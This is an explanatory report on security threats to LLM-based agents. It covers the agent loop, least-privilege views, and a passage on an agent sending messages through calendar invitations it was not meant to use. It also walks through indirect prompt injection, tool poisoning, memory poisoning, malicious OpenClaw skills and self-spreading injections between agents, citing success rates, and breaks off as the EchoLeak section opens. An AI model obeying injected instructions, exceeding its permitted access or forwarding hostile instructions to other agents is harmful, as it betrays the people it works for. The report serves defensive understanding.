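# Security threats to AI agents built on language models, and why they are hard to identify

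## What an LLM-based agent is and what counts as a threat to it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly reads information about its situation, chooses an action and carries it out through software tools. An LLM is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, and a tool is any function the agent can call, such as one that sends an email, queries a database or runs code. Companies sell agents that write software, browse the web and connect to other online services. Agent security concerns how such a system can leak information, alter records or spend money against the wishes of the people it works for. These failures are hard to identify, partly because the same software performs harmful and legitimate actions with the same valid password, so they often look alike from outside.

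The term "agent" has no settled definition. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for advice on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips the model with tools for taking "discretionary actions". Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, replied that agents vary greatly in design but share the ability to determine what actions to take and then take them. Discretion separates an agent from older automation, such as a script that forwards every invoice to the accounts department. Both act without supervision, but a programmer fixed the script's one action in advance, whereas an agent's model picks the action while the system is running.

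### The agent loop

Engineers call the ordinary software around the model the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The same procedure can drive a much simpler agent, such as an assistant with access to one person's email and calendar. Its owner might type a request to summarise this morning's inbox and book a meeting with anyone who asked for one.

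The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. It holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool (list messages, open a message, look up free times, create an event, send an email), anything the harness has fetched from the agent's memory, and the owner's request. Codex gives each message a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. The model then generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which names a tool and fills in the details the tool needs. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) dates this structured way of calling tools to 2023. In the example, the model requests a list of the morning's messages.

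The model cannot open the inbox, so the harness runs the call with the owner's credentials. It appends the result, say the text of eleven emails, to the previous context and sends the whole thing back to the model. One correspondent has proposed Thursday, so the model requests the free times on Thursday. The harness looks them up and appends them, the model requests a calendar event at three o'clock, and the harness creates it. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the owner instead of another tool call. Bolin points out that a single request from the owner can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the context grows with each one. When the context passes a set length, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items that represents it, then continues.

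Every effect on the world therefore passes through the harness. The harness can refuse a call, ask the owner to approve it, or run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network. How much the harness controls depends on the product. In Codex, for example, the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. These tools usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools and data.

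The eleven emails, which were written by strangers, are now in the same context as the owner's request. The model chooses its next action based on everything in that context, so the strangers can influence what the agent does.

### What an attacker can reach

A plain chatbot takes what its user types and returns text. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* and observe that many of a chatbot's failures go no further than its output unless a person or another program acts on it. An agent has more places where an attacker can get in, and an attack on it can have more consequences.

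Attacks through an agent's inputs require the least effort. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker enters the text into the agent's own input channel. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in material the agent will read while working, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and attributes the problem to the lack of any enforced boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. An attacker needs only the owner's address to reach the email assistant. Suppose one of the eleven emails includes a line telling the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside account, and the assistant does so. The attacker has then hijacked the agent, which is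 pursuing the attacker's goal with the owner's permissions. The owner may never see the line, having asked for a summary to avoid reading the emails.

Tools let an agent act on a bad answer. They also give attackers a way to influence the model, because whatever a tool returns goes into its context. Anthropic therefore treats a compromised tool as one that can both run hostile code and inject instructions. The danger is greatest with tools that run on someone else's server, since the operator can change what the tool does after the agent's owner has approved it. A locally installed tool stays at a version the owner can inspect. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions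 more often.

Memory, the information an agent keeps between tasks, can delay the harm that bad information causes. An email might mention in passing that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the assistant might save this as a useful fact. Three weeks later, it drafts a payment instruction with the wrong account number. Security researchers call the deliberate version memory poisoning. Anthropic points out that an agent can also cause the problem itself by saving a mistaken inference and treating it as settled from then on. In either case, a filter that scans incoming messages has run long before the harmful action, which looks like normal reasoning from trusted notes.

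Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens an agent uses to prove to other systems that it may act, whereas a chatbot may need none. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two everyday examples of agents with too much access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An attacker can steal credentials, particularly where an organisation never changes them or shares one key among several agents. But theft is often unnecessary, because an attacker who can influence the agent can make it use its own permissions on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy.

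An agent that trusts other agents can also be attacked through them. If the email assistant accepts whatever a colleague's scheduling agent sends it, anyone who controls the scheduling agent can use it to get into the inbox. Baek and colleagues note that when agents share a memory, a false entry by one can mislead others that never interacted with the attacker.

Anthropic based its March 2026 description of injection, poisoned memory and compromised tools on its own research and red teaming (authorised attempts to make a system fail), not on observed incidents, so it doesn't show how much of this had happened to real users.

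### Threats, attacks and incidents

Computer security has established terms for such cases, and most of them apply to agents. They start from three properties that a secure system preserves, which the U.S. Code defines in *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means maintaining authorised restrictions on who may see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access to information. The forwarded contract is a loss of confidentiality, and the false bank details are a loss of integrity. An email that makes the assistant reread the same thread until it has used up its budget causes a loss of availability.

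Four further terms describe how a property comes to be lost:

- A threat, under NIST's *threat* entry in its glossary, is any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation, its assets or individuals through an information system, for example by unauthorised access or disclosure. The glossary collects more than a dozen variants of the wording.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that makes such harm possible. Several of the definitions under NIST's *vulnerability* cover weaknesses that somebody exploits on purpose and also weaknesses that an event triggers by accident.
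- An attack requires intent. The main definition under NIST's *attack* is malicious activity that attempts to collect, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information or the systems that hold it.
- An incident, in the U.S. Code, is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises one of the three properties "without lawful authority", or one that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy.

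In the email example, the vulnerability is that the model may follow an instruction in a stranger's message and the harness does not block mail to unknown addresses. The threat is the possibility that someone will exploit this. The hostile email is the attack, whether or not it works. The incident can begin before the contract is sent, because imminent jeopardy is enough. A count of incidents can therefore include cases without realised harm, meaning consequences that a real party suffers.

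The last of the four terms is hard to apply to agents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard guidance on the subject, adopts the statutory definition and illustrates it with seven examples, all involving an attacker. Anthropic objects that some harmful agent behaviour has no attacker and fits the definition badly. In one of its cases, an agent without access to email discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The user had granted it access to the calendar, so it arguably had lawful authority to do this.

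This seems right about the first half of the definition but less so about the second. If the organisation's written policy forbids the agent to send messages, the edited invitation may well violate that policy, and the event then counts as an incident whatever its cause. If nobody wrote such a rule, the definition does have a gap. Baek and colleagues address the difficulty differently. They keep the three traditional properties and add several for agents, including goal integrity. An agent has goal integrity when it pursues the objective it was authorised to pursue, within the constraints that came with it.

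### Which threats are specific to agents

Every LLM-based agent contains a language model, so every known attack on language models is in some sense an attack on agents. Readers would learn little about agents from a long list of all these attacks. Baek and colleagues therefore excluded work that concerned only a standalone model from their review. They included a study of a general attack on language models only if the attack exploited a capability specific to agents, affected such a capability, or went through one in the experiment. The capabilities they list are autonomous planning, persistent memory, tool use, communication with other agents and interaction with an environment.

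A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety restrictions, and the rule excludes generic ones. Suppose a user uses an elaborate role-play to get the model inside the email assistant to write a convincing fraudulent letter from a bank, and the letter only appears on the screen. The model would have written the same letter with no inbox, calendar or memory attached, so the jailbreak doesn't count as a threat to the agent. If the same role-play leads the assistant to send the letter to everyone in the owner's address book, it does count, because the attack has worked through a tool.

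Under this rule, testing an attack through an agent's capabilities is enough to make it "agent-specific", so an old jailbreak can qualify once a researcher tries it on an agent with tools. That is reasonable for selecting studies, which was the rule's purpose, but it means that whether an attack counts as agent-specific depends partly on how researchers tested it.

NIST instead defined its scope by what the system can do. It asked for information on agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots, as well as document-retrieval systems that do not act autonomously. It also excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which concerns what people do with agents rather than what can happen to them. The two tests can give different results. An assistant that could only read mail and keep private notes would fall outside NIST's scope, but a study that poisoned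 those notes would meet Baek and colleagues' test.

### Three views of the main source of danger

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what makes agents dangerous. One view is that agents are ordinary IT systems to which organisations have given too much access, and that the main remedy is least privilege, the established practice of giving a user or program only the access its task needs. Another is that the weakness lies in the language model, which cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from other text it reads. A third is that the danger lies in the agent's own behaviour, since an agent can do harm while pursuing the task it was given even if nobody has attacked it.

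These are differences of emphasis, and one organisation may hold all three views. In a single document, Anthropic recommends least privilege, states that an agent has no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from injected instructions, and describes harm by uncompromised agents that are working properly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also cover excessive permissions, injection and unintended behaviour in one piece of guidance. David C puts the fault in the model, but his main advice is to restrict what the surrounding system allows the model to do. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports wide agreement among those who responded to NIST that agents present novel threats, and that fundamental security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

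The emphasis affects which remedy an organisation relies on. Narrow permissions would limit what the hostile email could achieve, but the assistant must still read mail and book meetings, and an attacker can target that remaining access. A model that always recognised a stranger's instructions would ignore the hostile email, but it could still misunderstand its owner and book the wrong meeting.

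## The view that agents are ordinary IT systems with too much access

A language model chooses an agent's actions, but ordinary software carries them out. An email assistant, for example, reads the inbox through a mail server, proves its identity with a token and runs on a networked computer. It can forward a contract to a stranger only if a server accepts its token and no rule blocks the address. Security engineers have decades of experience with such systems, and people who hold this view want that experience applied to agents because they think most of the damage comes from access that nobody should have granted.

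The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies state that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". AI runs on software and hardware, operates over networks and exchanges data with other services, so it faces many of the same threats as an organisation's other systems. The agencies therefore advise managing AI security within existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They expect autonomy to amplify conventional risks, which is a reason to apply the conventional controls more strictly.

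Several industry groups hold a similar view. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has summarised two of the submissions to NIST. The Cybersecurity Coalition describes agentic AI as an evolution of AI and asks NIST to build on its existing standards. The Better Identity Coalition wants any discussion of agent security to begin with identity. A service needs to distinguish a person from an agent acting for that person, and both from a malicious bot. People also need a way to delegate a single task without handing over their own passwords.

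Few of these groups claim that nothing has changed. The Cybersecurity Coalition lists places where agents break traditional assumptions, in line with the other responses that Riggs and colleagues summarised. Others reject the premise, including Mackoul (2026), who calls agent security "fundamentally different" in many ways from past cybersecurity challenges in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium.

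### How excessive access leads to harm

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a script. A programmer can read the script and list the files it opens, but whoever sets up an agent has to guess what it will need. Guessing too little interrupts the work, and the easy way to avoid interruptions is to grant access to a whole system instead of one function. The harm comes later, when a mistake or an attack leads the agent to use permissions it never needed for its normal work.

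Limiting an agent's access can be quite simple. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collects advice from Reddit users who run agents, one of whom recommended giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only create pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone else has to accept, so an agent with this token can propose bad code but can't add it to the product. *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Metin, Karaca and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to a "Principle of Least Agency", under which an agent gets only the permissions and tools it needs.

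In the confused deputy pattern, the person making a request has fewer rights than the program that carries it out. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch to every machine and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The file system checks only the agent's permissions, not the insider's. Narrower access would have prevented the agent from deleting the logs, since patching does not require it. It would not help if the insider asked for something the agent legitimately does for other people. In that case, the system also has to check the rights of the person making the request.

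An attacker with stolen credentials doesn't need the model, because a service that accepts a key generally accepts it from anyone who holds it. Someone who copies the key from a configuration file can call the service from another computer, where neither the model's training nor the harness can stop the request, and the log records the agent's name. If five agents share the key, the owner can't tell which one leaked it and has to interrupt all five to cancel it. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, with credentials that expire when the job is complete, so that a stolen key works only until then.

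Permissions can also become outdated. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent sorts tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system decides what the component may do only once, at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent relies on the stored decision, the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check each time. Checking every request would let the system act on anything the organisation had learned since start-up, such as a warning about the supplier. These checks would help little if nobody had noticed the compromise and the policy still allowed the action.

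The attacker in this scenario then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, which run in the same poorly separated environment. Security engineers call this lateral movement. The usual defence is segmentation, dividing a network so that control of one part does not give access to another.

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, report poor separation in two proprietary agent systems that their team at IBM Research attacked, with authorisation, in 2025. One was an assistant that fixes bugs in code repositories. After gaining control of its container, the testers could reach cloud storage that held copies of the repositories subscribed to the service. The other was a platform for building agents. It kept data in storage between sessions, so one user might have been able to read what another had left behind.

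An attacker can compromise an agent by getting its owner to install hostile software. In tool squatting, the attacker publishes a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. If the owner, or an agent that loads new packages by itself, picks the wrong entry, the malicious tool runs with the same trust as the agent's other tools. Its description may also contain instructions aimed at the model. The conventional defence is an allow list, which lets the agent install and call only approved versions of approved tools.

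### The procurement agent

The agencies combine several of these weaknesses in a hypothetical scenario. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers on its own. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it evaluates these permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking them.

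An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation considers low-risk, and gains the agent's privileges through it. Using crafted requests, the attacker gets contracts changed and payments approved, which a normal user could not do. No alert goes off, and the audit log records each action under the trusted agent's identity. The log therefore looks legitimate, and the organisation is slow to discover the fraud.

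The agencies recommend a control for every link in this chain, though they do not match the controls to the steps themselves. The matching might look like this:

| Step | What happens | Conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation grants broad access to finance, email and contracts. | Least privilege: the agent can approve a purchase but can't edit a contract. |
| 2 | It evaluates permissions only at deployment. | Authorisation at each request, with temporary credentials for privileged actions. |
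| 3 | Other agents trust the procurement agent's actions. | Segmentation, and checks whenever one agent hands work to another. |
| 4 | An attacker compromises a low-risk tool. | An allow list of verified versions, and isolation of the tool from the agent's credentials. |
| 5 | The attacker has contracts changed and payments approved. | Separation of duties, and human approval for high-impact actions. |
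| 6 | The logs look normal. | Logs that record which tool and which person a request came from, with independent monitoring. |

These controls are not equally strong. Vetting the tool before installation does not protect against an attacker who compromises it later, unless the organisation also pins the version and keeps verifying it. Authorising each request fails if the system checks only whether the procurement agent may approve payments, because the agent has that permission. The system has to check the particular payment, for example by matching it to an order that somebody else placed. Better logs shorten the fraud but do not prevent the first payment. Separation of duties seems stronger, because an attacker would need to control two agents with different credentials, one to change the contract and another to approve the payment.

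The main attraction of this view is that limiting an agent's access does not require the model to detect attacks. Similarly, an accounts department can limit how much a dishonest clerk can steal without knowing which clerks are dishonest.

The scenario doesn't specify how the attacker gets from the tool to the agent. If the tool runs with the agent's credentials, excessive access explains the whole loss. If the tool instead returns instructions that the model follows, excessive access explains only how much the attacker could do next.

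### OpenClaw

In early 2026, attackers targeted users of OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot, then Moltbot), an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their files, email and messaging apps. Researchers documented two separate problems: exposed installations and malicious add-ons.

By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access, but many owners put it directly on the public internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January by searching for the title of OpenClaw's control page (*OpenClaw in the Wild*, 2026). The count shows that outsiders could reach the page, but not that they could take control. In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the security rating firm SecurityScorecard also reported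 tens of thousands of exposed installations, and judged that attackers could run their own code on many of them. It concluded that the immediate risk came from access and exposed infrastructure rather than from autonomy. SiliconANGLE's news report on the firm's findings, *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), attributes the exposure to badly configured access controls and publicly known flaws.

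Owners could weaken their installations further. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming OpenClaw* that the settings let users turn off both the sandbox and the check on an add-on's digital signature.

The add-ons, called skills, are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. OpenClaw users get them from a marketplace called ClawHub. Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, with help from an OpenClaw agent. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to come from one campaign. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

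Most of these skills worked the same way. They had professional-looking pages and ordinary purposes, such as summarising YouTube videos. Under "Prerequisites", each page listed a helper program to install first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which automated antivirus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac, the user had to copy a script into the terminal, which then downloaded the malware. Koi identified the Mac program as a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, private documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. To attract people who own such wallets, 111 skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Another 29 had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

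*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing a skill required only one text file and an account more than a week old, and that no marketplace tied publications to a verified identity. The paper cites an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, which by 5 February had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to a single account. Koi reported fewer eleven days later, so the size of the campaign is uncertain. Both counts are of malicious packages and don't measure how many people installed one or lost anything.

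The malicious skills found on ClawHub support this view fairly well. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 703 of them and found that 86.3% used a fake prerequisite. It describes most of the sample as supply-chain abuse and "not a new class of attack". Attackers had long used the same methods against the public libraries that programmers download code from.

VirusTotal, an ordinary security tool that runs files through many antivirus engines, also did well against these skills. Its detection rate was 66 percentage points higher on the skills from ClawHub than on the researchers' full benchmark, where it caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills. The researchers had generated most of the skills in the full benchmark themselves to cover a wide range of attacks. The ClawHub result may overstate how well VirusTotal works, because a collection of malicious skills that somebody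 has already found probably contains too many that are easy to find.

Twelve of the 703 skills, or 1.7%, attacked the agent's goals, identity or order of instructions instead of the computer. One rewrote the agent's statement of purpose so that the agent would serve the attacker and spread the new purpose to other agents. Guo and colleagues found no counterpart to these attacks in malicious code libraries.

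Researchers also disagree about how ordinary the main campaign was. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, states that 91% of the malicious skills included prompt injection, whereas Guo and colleagues found it nearly absent from their sample. They may be classifying the same text differently. An instruction to install a fake helper is a traditional scam if a person follows it, but it looks much more like prompt injection if the agent does.

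How much of the OpenClaw case this view can explain depends on whether a person or the agent ran the hostile command. A person who pasted it into a terminal installed malware in the usual way, and the agent served only as bait. If the agent ran the command, its failure to question the instruction was part of the cause. Access would still have mattered, since an agent without permission to install software could not have complied. OpenClaw did little to restrict access in this way. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, malicious skills are powerful because nothing isolates a skill from the agent's own authority, so whoever controls an installed skill can act through the accounts the agent is logged in to.

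Reports from users and developers suggest a similar balance. Akhond and colleagues examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and labelled the weaknesses using a standard catalogue of software flaws. Of the 521 labels, 35.3% concerned access and 16.7% concerned injection, a category that included ordinary failures to validate input as well as prompt injection. Each label recorded evidence of a weakness, whether or not anyone had confirmed that an attacker could exploit it. People also tend to report the problems they know how to look for, so familiar ones may be overrepresented. The researchers argue that these were not merely ordinary bugs in a new application, because the agent makes familiar flaws worse. For example, text on a web page can trigger an agent's use of a broad permission.

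### When the agent needs the access

The main objection to this view is that an agent with only the access it needs can still be steered into misusing it. For example, a procurement agent must be able to approve payments to be useful, and that access also lets it approve the wrong ones.

Defenders of the view can reply that an owner who limits an agent's access at least knows the worst outcome in advance. Suppose the procurement agent can pay only suppliers already on file, up to £5,000 per invoice and £20,000 per day, and the payment system enforces these limits whatever the model outputs. An attacker who fully controls the agent can then steal at most £20,000 a day. The owner can weigh that figure against the value of the agent's work and decide whether to accept the risk, without estimating how likely the model is to be manipulated. The owner has no such figure if the agent has the broad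 access described in the agencies' scenario.

The reply is a good one for payments, though the limit applies to each day and not to the whole fraud. If the log looks normal and nobody notices for ten working days, the loss can reach £200,000. The reply is weaker for confidential information, because an agent that can read every contract and write to outside suppliers could give away all the contracts in a single message. The owner knows this in advance too, but a smaller daily limit on messages would do little to reduce the damage.

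The reply also assumes that an agent's stated permissions match what it can actually do. The developers of the bug-fixing assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested thought they had restricted it by allowing only commands from an approved list, which excluded those they considered dangerous. But some of the approved commands had little-known features that could run other programs, so a malicious bug report could lead the assistant to execute almost anything. The earlier example of an agent that had no email access but could pass messages through calendar invitations is a milder case of the same problem.

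The assistant's developers had also assumed that their cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had hosted other applications. Eykholt and colleagues note that a traditional application offers a fixed set of functions, while an agent can write and run new code in response to outside input. They regard many agent vulnerabilities as familiar weaknesses, but found that protection designed for other software was inadequate. Their results support applying established security principles to agents, but not assuming that an organisation's existing defences already cover them.

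An owner may correctly work out the worst an agent could do with its access and find it unacceptable, yet be unable to reduce that access. A hospital's agent, for example, might need both to read patients' records and to send messages to outside clinics to do its job. The hospital would then have to require a person to approve each message or rely on the model not to be manipulated.

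## The view that the weakness lies in the model's inability to separate instructions from data

A hospital that relies on its agent to resist manipulation needs the underlying language model to distinguish the hospital's instructions from everything else in the context. People who hold this view think no current model can do this reliably. They also doubt that a patch could fix the problem, because it comes from how language models work.

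The harness joins the developer's instructions, the owner's request and any emails into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, and in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Labels such as "system" and "user" are part of the sequence too. Training can make the model likely to give more weight to text with a higher-priority label, but nothing prevents it from acting on a sentence in an email.

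He contrasts this with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname, building each command by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks. A visitor can type a quotation mark to end the surname early, then add their own command, which the database runs. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with an empty slot and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the slot, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as a surname to search for.

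A prompt has no separate slot for data. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may not be a good use for a language model.

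This is partly a forecast, and the lack of a boundary in today's models does not prove that future models will lack one. But even a new kind of model might not be enough. The website's programmer knows in advance which part of the query is the command. The email assistant's owner asked it to book a meeting with anyone who wanted one, so it has to act on a stranger's request to meet on Thursday but ignore a stranger's request for the contract, and both may be in the same email. The assistant should follow only the requests its owner would want it to, and only the model is in a position to judge which those are.

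### Injection through a web page or document

In the earliest attacks, the attacker typed instructions directly to the model. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with identifying two kinds, one that makes a model abandon its task for the attacker's and one that makes it reveal its hidden instructions. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that hidden text on a web page could lead a chatbot to override its system rules, so the attacker no longer needed access to the chatbot.

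David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate adds text to their CV that human readers can't see, telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's software places the CV after its own instruction to score the candidate, so the model reads both and may return a high score. The candidate controlled only the CV, and the recruiter sees an ordinary document with a high score.

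The effect of such a CV normally ends when the software discards the context. A web page can do harm for longer, because it shows the same text to every agent that visits until someone takes it down.

### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

An agent can also take in hostile text before it starts work, because the harness puts a description of each tool into the context, and the tool's supplier writes that description. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, calls the abuse of these descriptions "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). The attacker has to control an MCP server that the user has connected to the agent.

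The company demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a popular programming agent, with a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read a file of stored credentials and a private key, and to pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. The agent did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog box showed a short summary and hid the key the agent was about to send.

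In another demonstration, the agent had access to the malicious adding tool and a trusted tool for sending email. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead. The agent did not need to call the adding tool, so the user saw only a call to the trusted email tool.

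The poisoned description stays in effect while the server is connected. The operator may wait to add it until the user has approved the tool. Pinning the version prevents this later change, but it doesn't help a user who approved a hostile description they couldn't see. The software developer Simon Willison sees tool poisoning as an example of the general weakness that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

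Invariant Labs showed that these attacks were possible, and did not measure how often they work.

### Memory poisoning

An injection saved to an agent's memory can affect later tasks. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) separately measured the three stages of this attack: the agent saves a false memory while processing the attacker's document, retrieves it during a later task, and acts on it. The attacker needs to control only the document, and does not need to see the memory store or take part in the later conversation. For example, a shared file could lead an assistant to record that its user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The user sees nothing unusual at the time, and when the assistant uploads a file there weeks later, it appears to be following the user's own preference.

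In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how far a single exposure to an attacker's text can affect an agent's later tasks. They built sequences of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, began each task with a fresh context, so only its memory could carry anything over from earlier ones. During the first task, the researchers added the attacker's text to the result of one tool call and did not interfere again. They repeated this with five memory systems that developers can add to an agent.

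In 93 sequences where all the tasks belonged to one field, every memory system let some attacks through. A simple attack text led the agent to carry out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 15% of sequences with Mem0, the least affected system, and in 46% with A-MEM, the most affected. The researchers then had another model repeatedly revise the text to suit each memory system, which raised the range to between 30% (Graphiti) and 71% (A-MEM).

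With A-MEM and the revised text, the agent did what the attacker wanted during the first task in only 19% of sequences. Anyone who watched only that task would have missed most of the sequences in which the agent obeyed the attacker later.

The systems differ because they process memories differently. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and loses some of the attacker's text in the process. Graphiti saved some form of the simple text in almost every run but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. Poisoned entries could also multiply in all five systems. An agent that acts on a false memory may record what it did, creating a new entry with the same content, so deleting the original may not be enough.

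The agents in these runs started with empty memories, which favours the attacker because there is little else to retrieve. Yang and colleagues also tried longer sequences of mixed tasks, in which the agent had already stored about 50 harmless conversations. In those sequences, the revised attack never worked with the Letta memory system. With Memora, it succeeded in only 5% of later tasks, but it succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences. The second figure matters more to an owner whose agent runs for months.

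A developer can make an agent harder to poison by having it save and recall less, but this also makes the agent less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares OpenClaw with Hermes, another open-source agent. Hermes copies its stored memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, so a false entry comes back automatically. Its memories influenced later sessions more often than OpenClaw's, though the rate was above zero for both agents and for every type of attack tested.

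### Spread from one agent to another

If an agent can send messages, an injection can instruct the agent to pass the injection on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of experimental trading systems built on language models, traces this idea through several laboratory demonstrations. One of these, Morris II, used an email containing a self-copying prompt. Each assistant that processed the email leaked data and forwarded the prompt to the next.

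Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports a test on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, could post in forums, message one another and send money. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. The attacker sent one agent a single message, presented as a relay game, that asked it to send back its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' owners.

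That was one chain among six agents, so it gives no success rate. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,250 trials on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in a closed network. The attacker could post in a channel the agents shared, publish a skill or put up a web page. An infected agent had to get a new one to save hostile instructions in the configuration file that OpenClaw loads at startup. A trial counted as a success only if the new agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on.

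The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. It worked most often when the infected agent recommended a malicious skill (82%), and less often through a direct message (55%) or a web page (51%). The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5 across the five models tested. None of the five came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the experiment doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against agents built on those companies' models.

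People in the shared channel could see the messages, but they looked like routine setup advice for a new member. The effect lasted much longer than in Microsoft's test. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials, and the hostile instructions were still in the file every time. Chains weakened when agents had to repeat the instructions in their own messages, because each model reworded them a little and they gradually lost their authority. Those chains averaged three of five possible hops, compared with 4.8 for chains that spread through skills, which pass on the same file each time.

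### EchoLeak

The best-documented injection attack on a widely used product is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. More than 10,000 businesses had integrated Copilot into their work by mid-2024. It answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats, and adding whatever seems relevant to the model's context. Although only employees can ask it questions, text from outsiders can enter that context, because anyone can email an employee.

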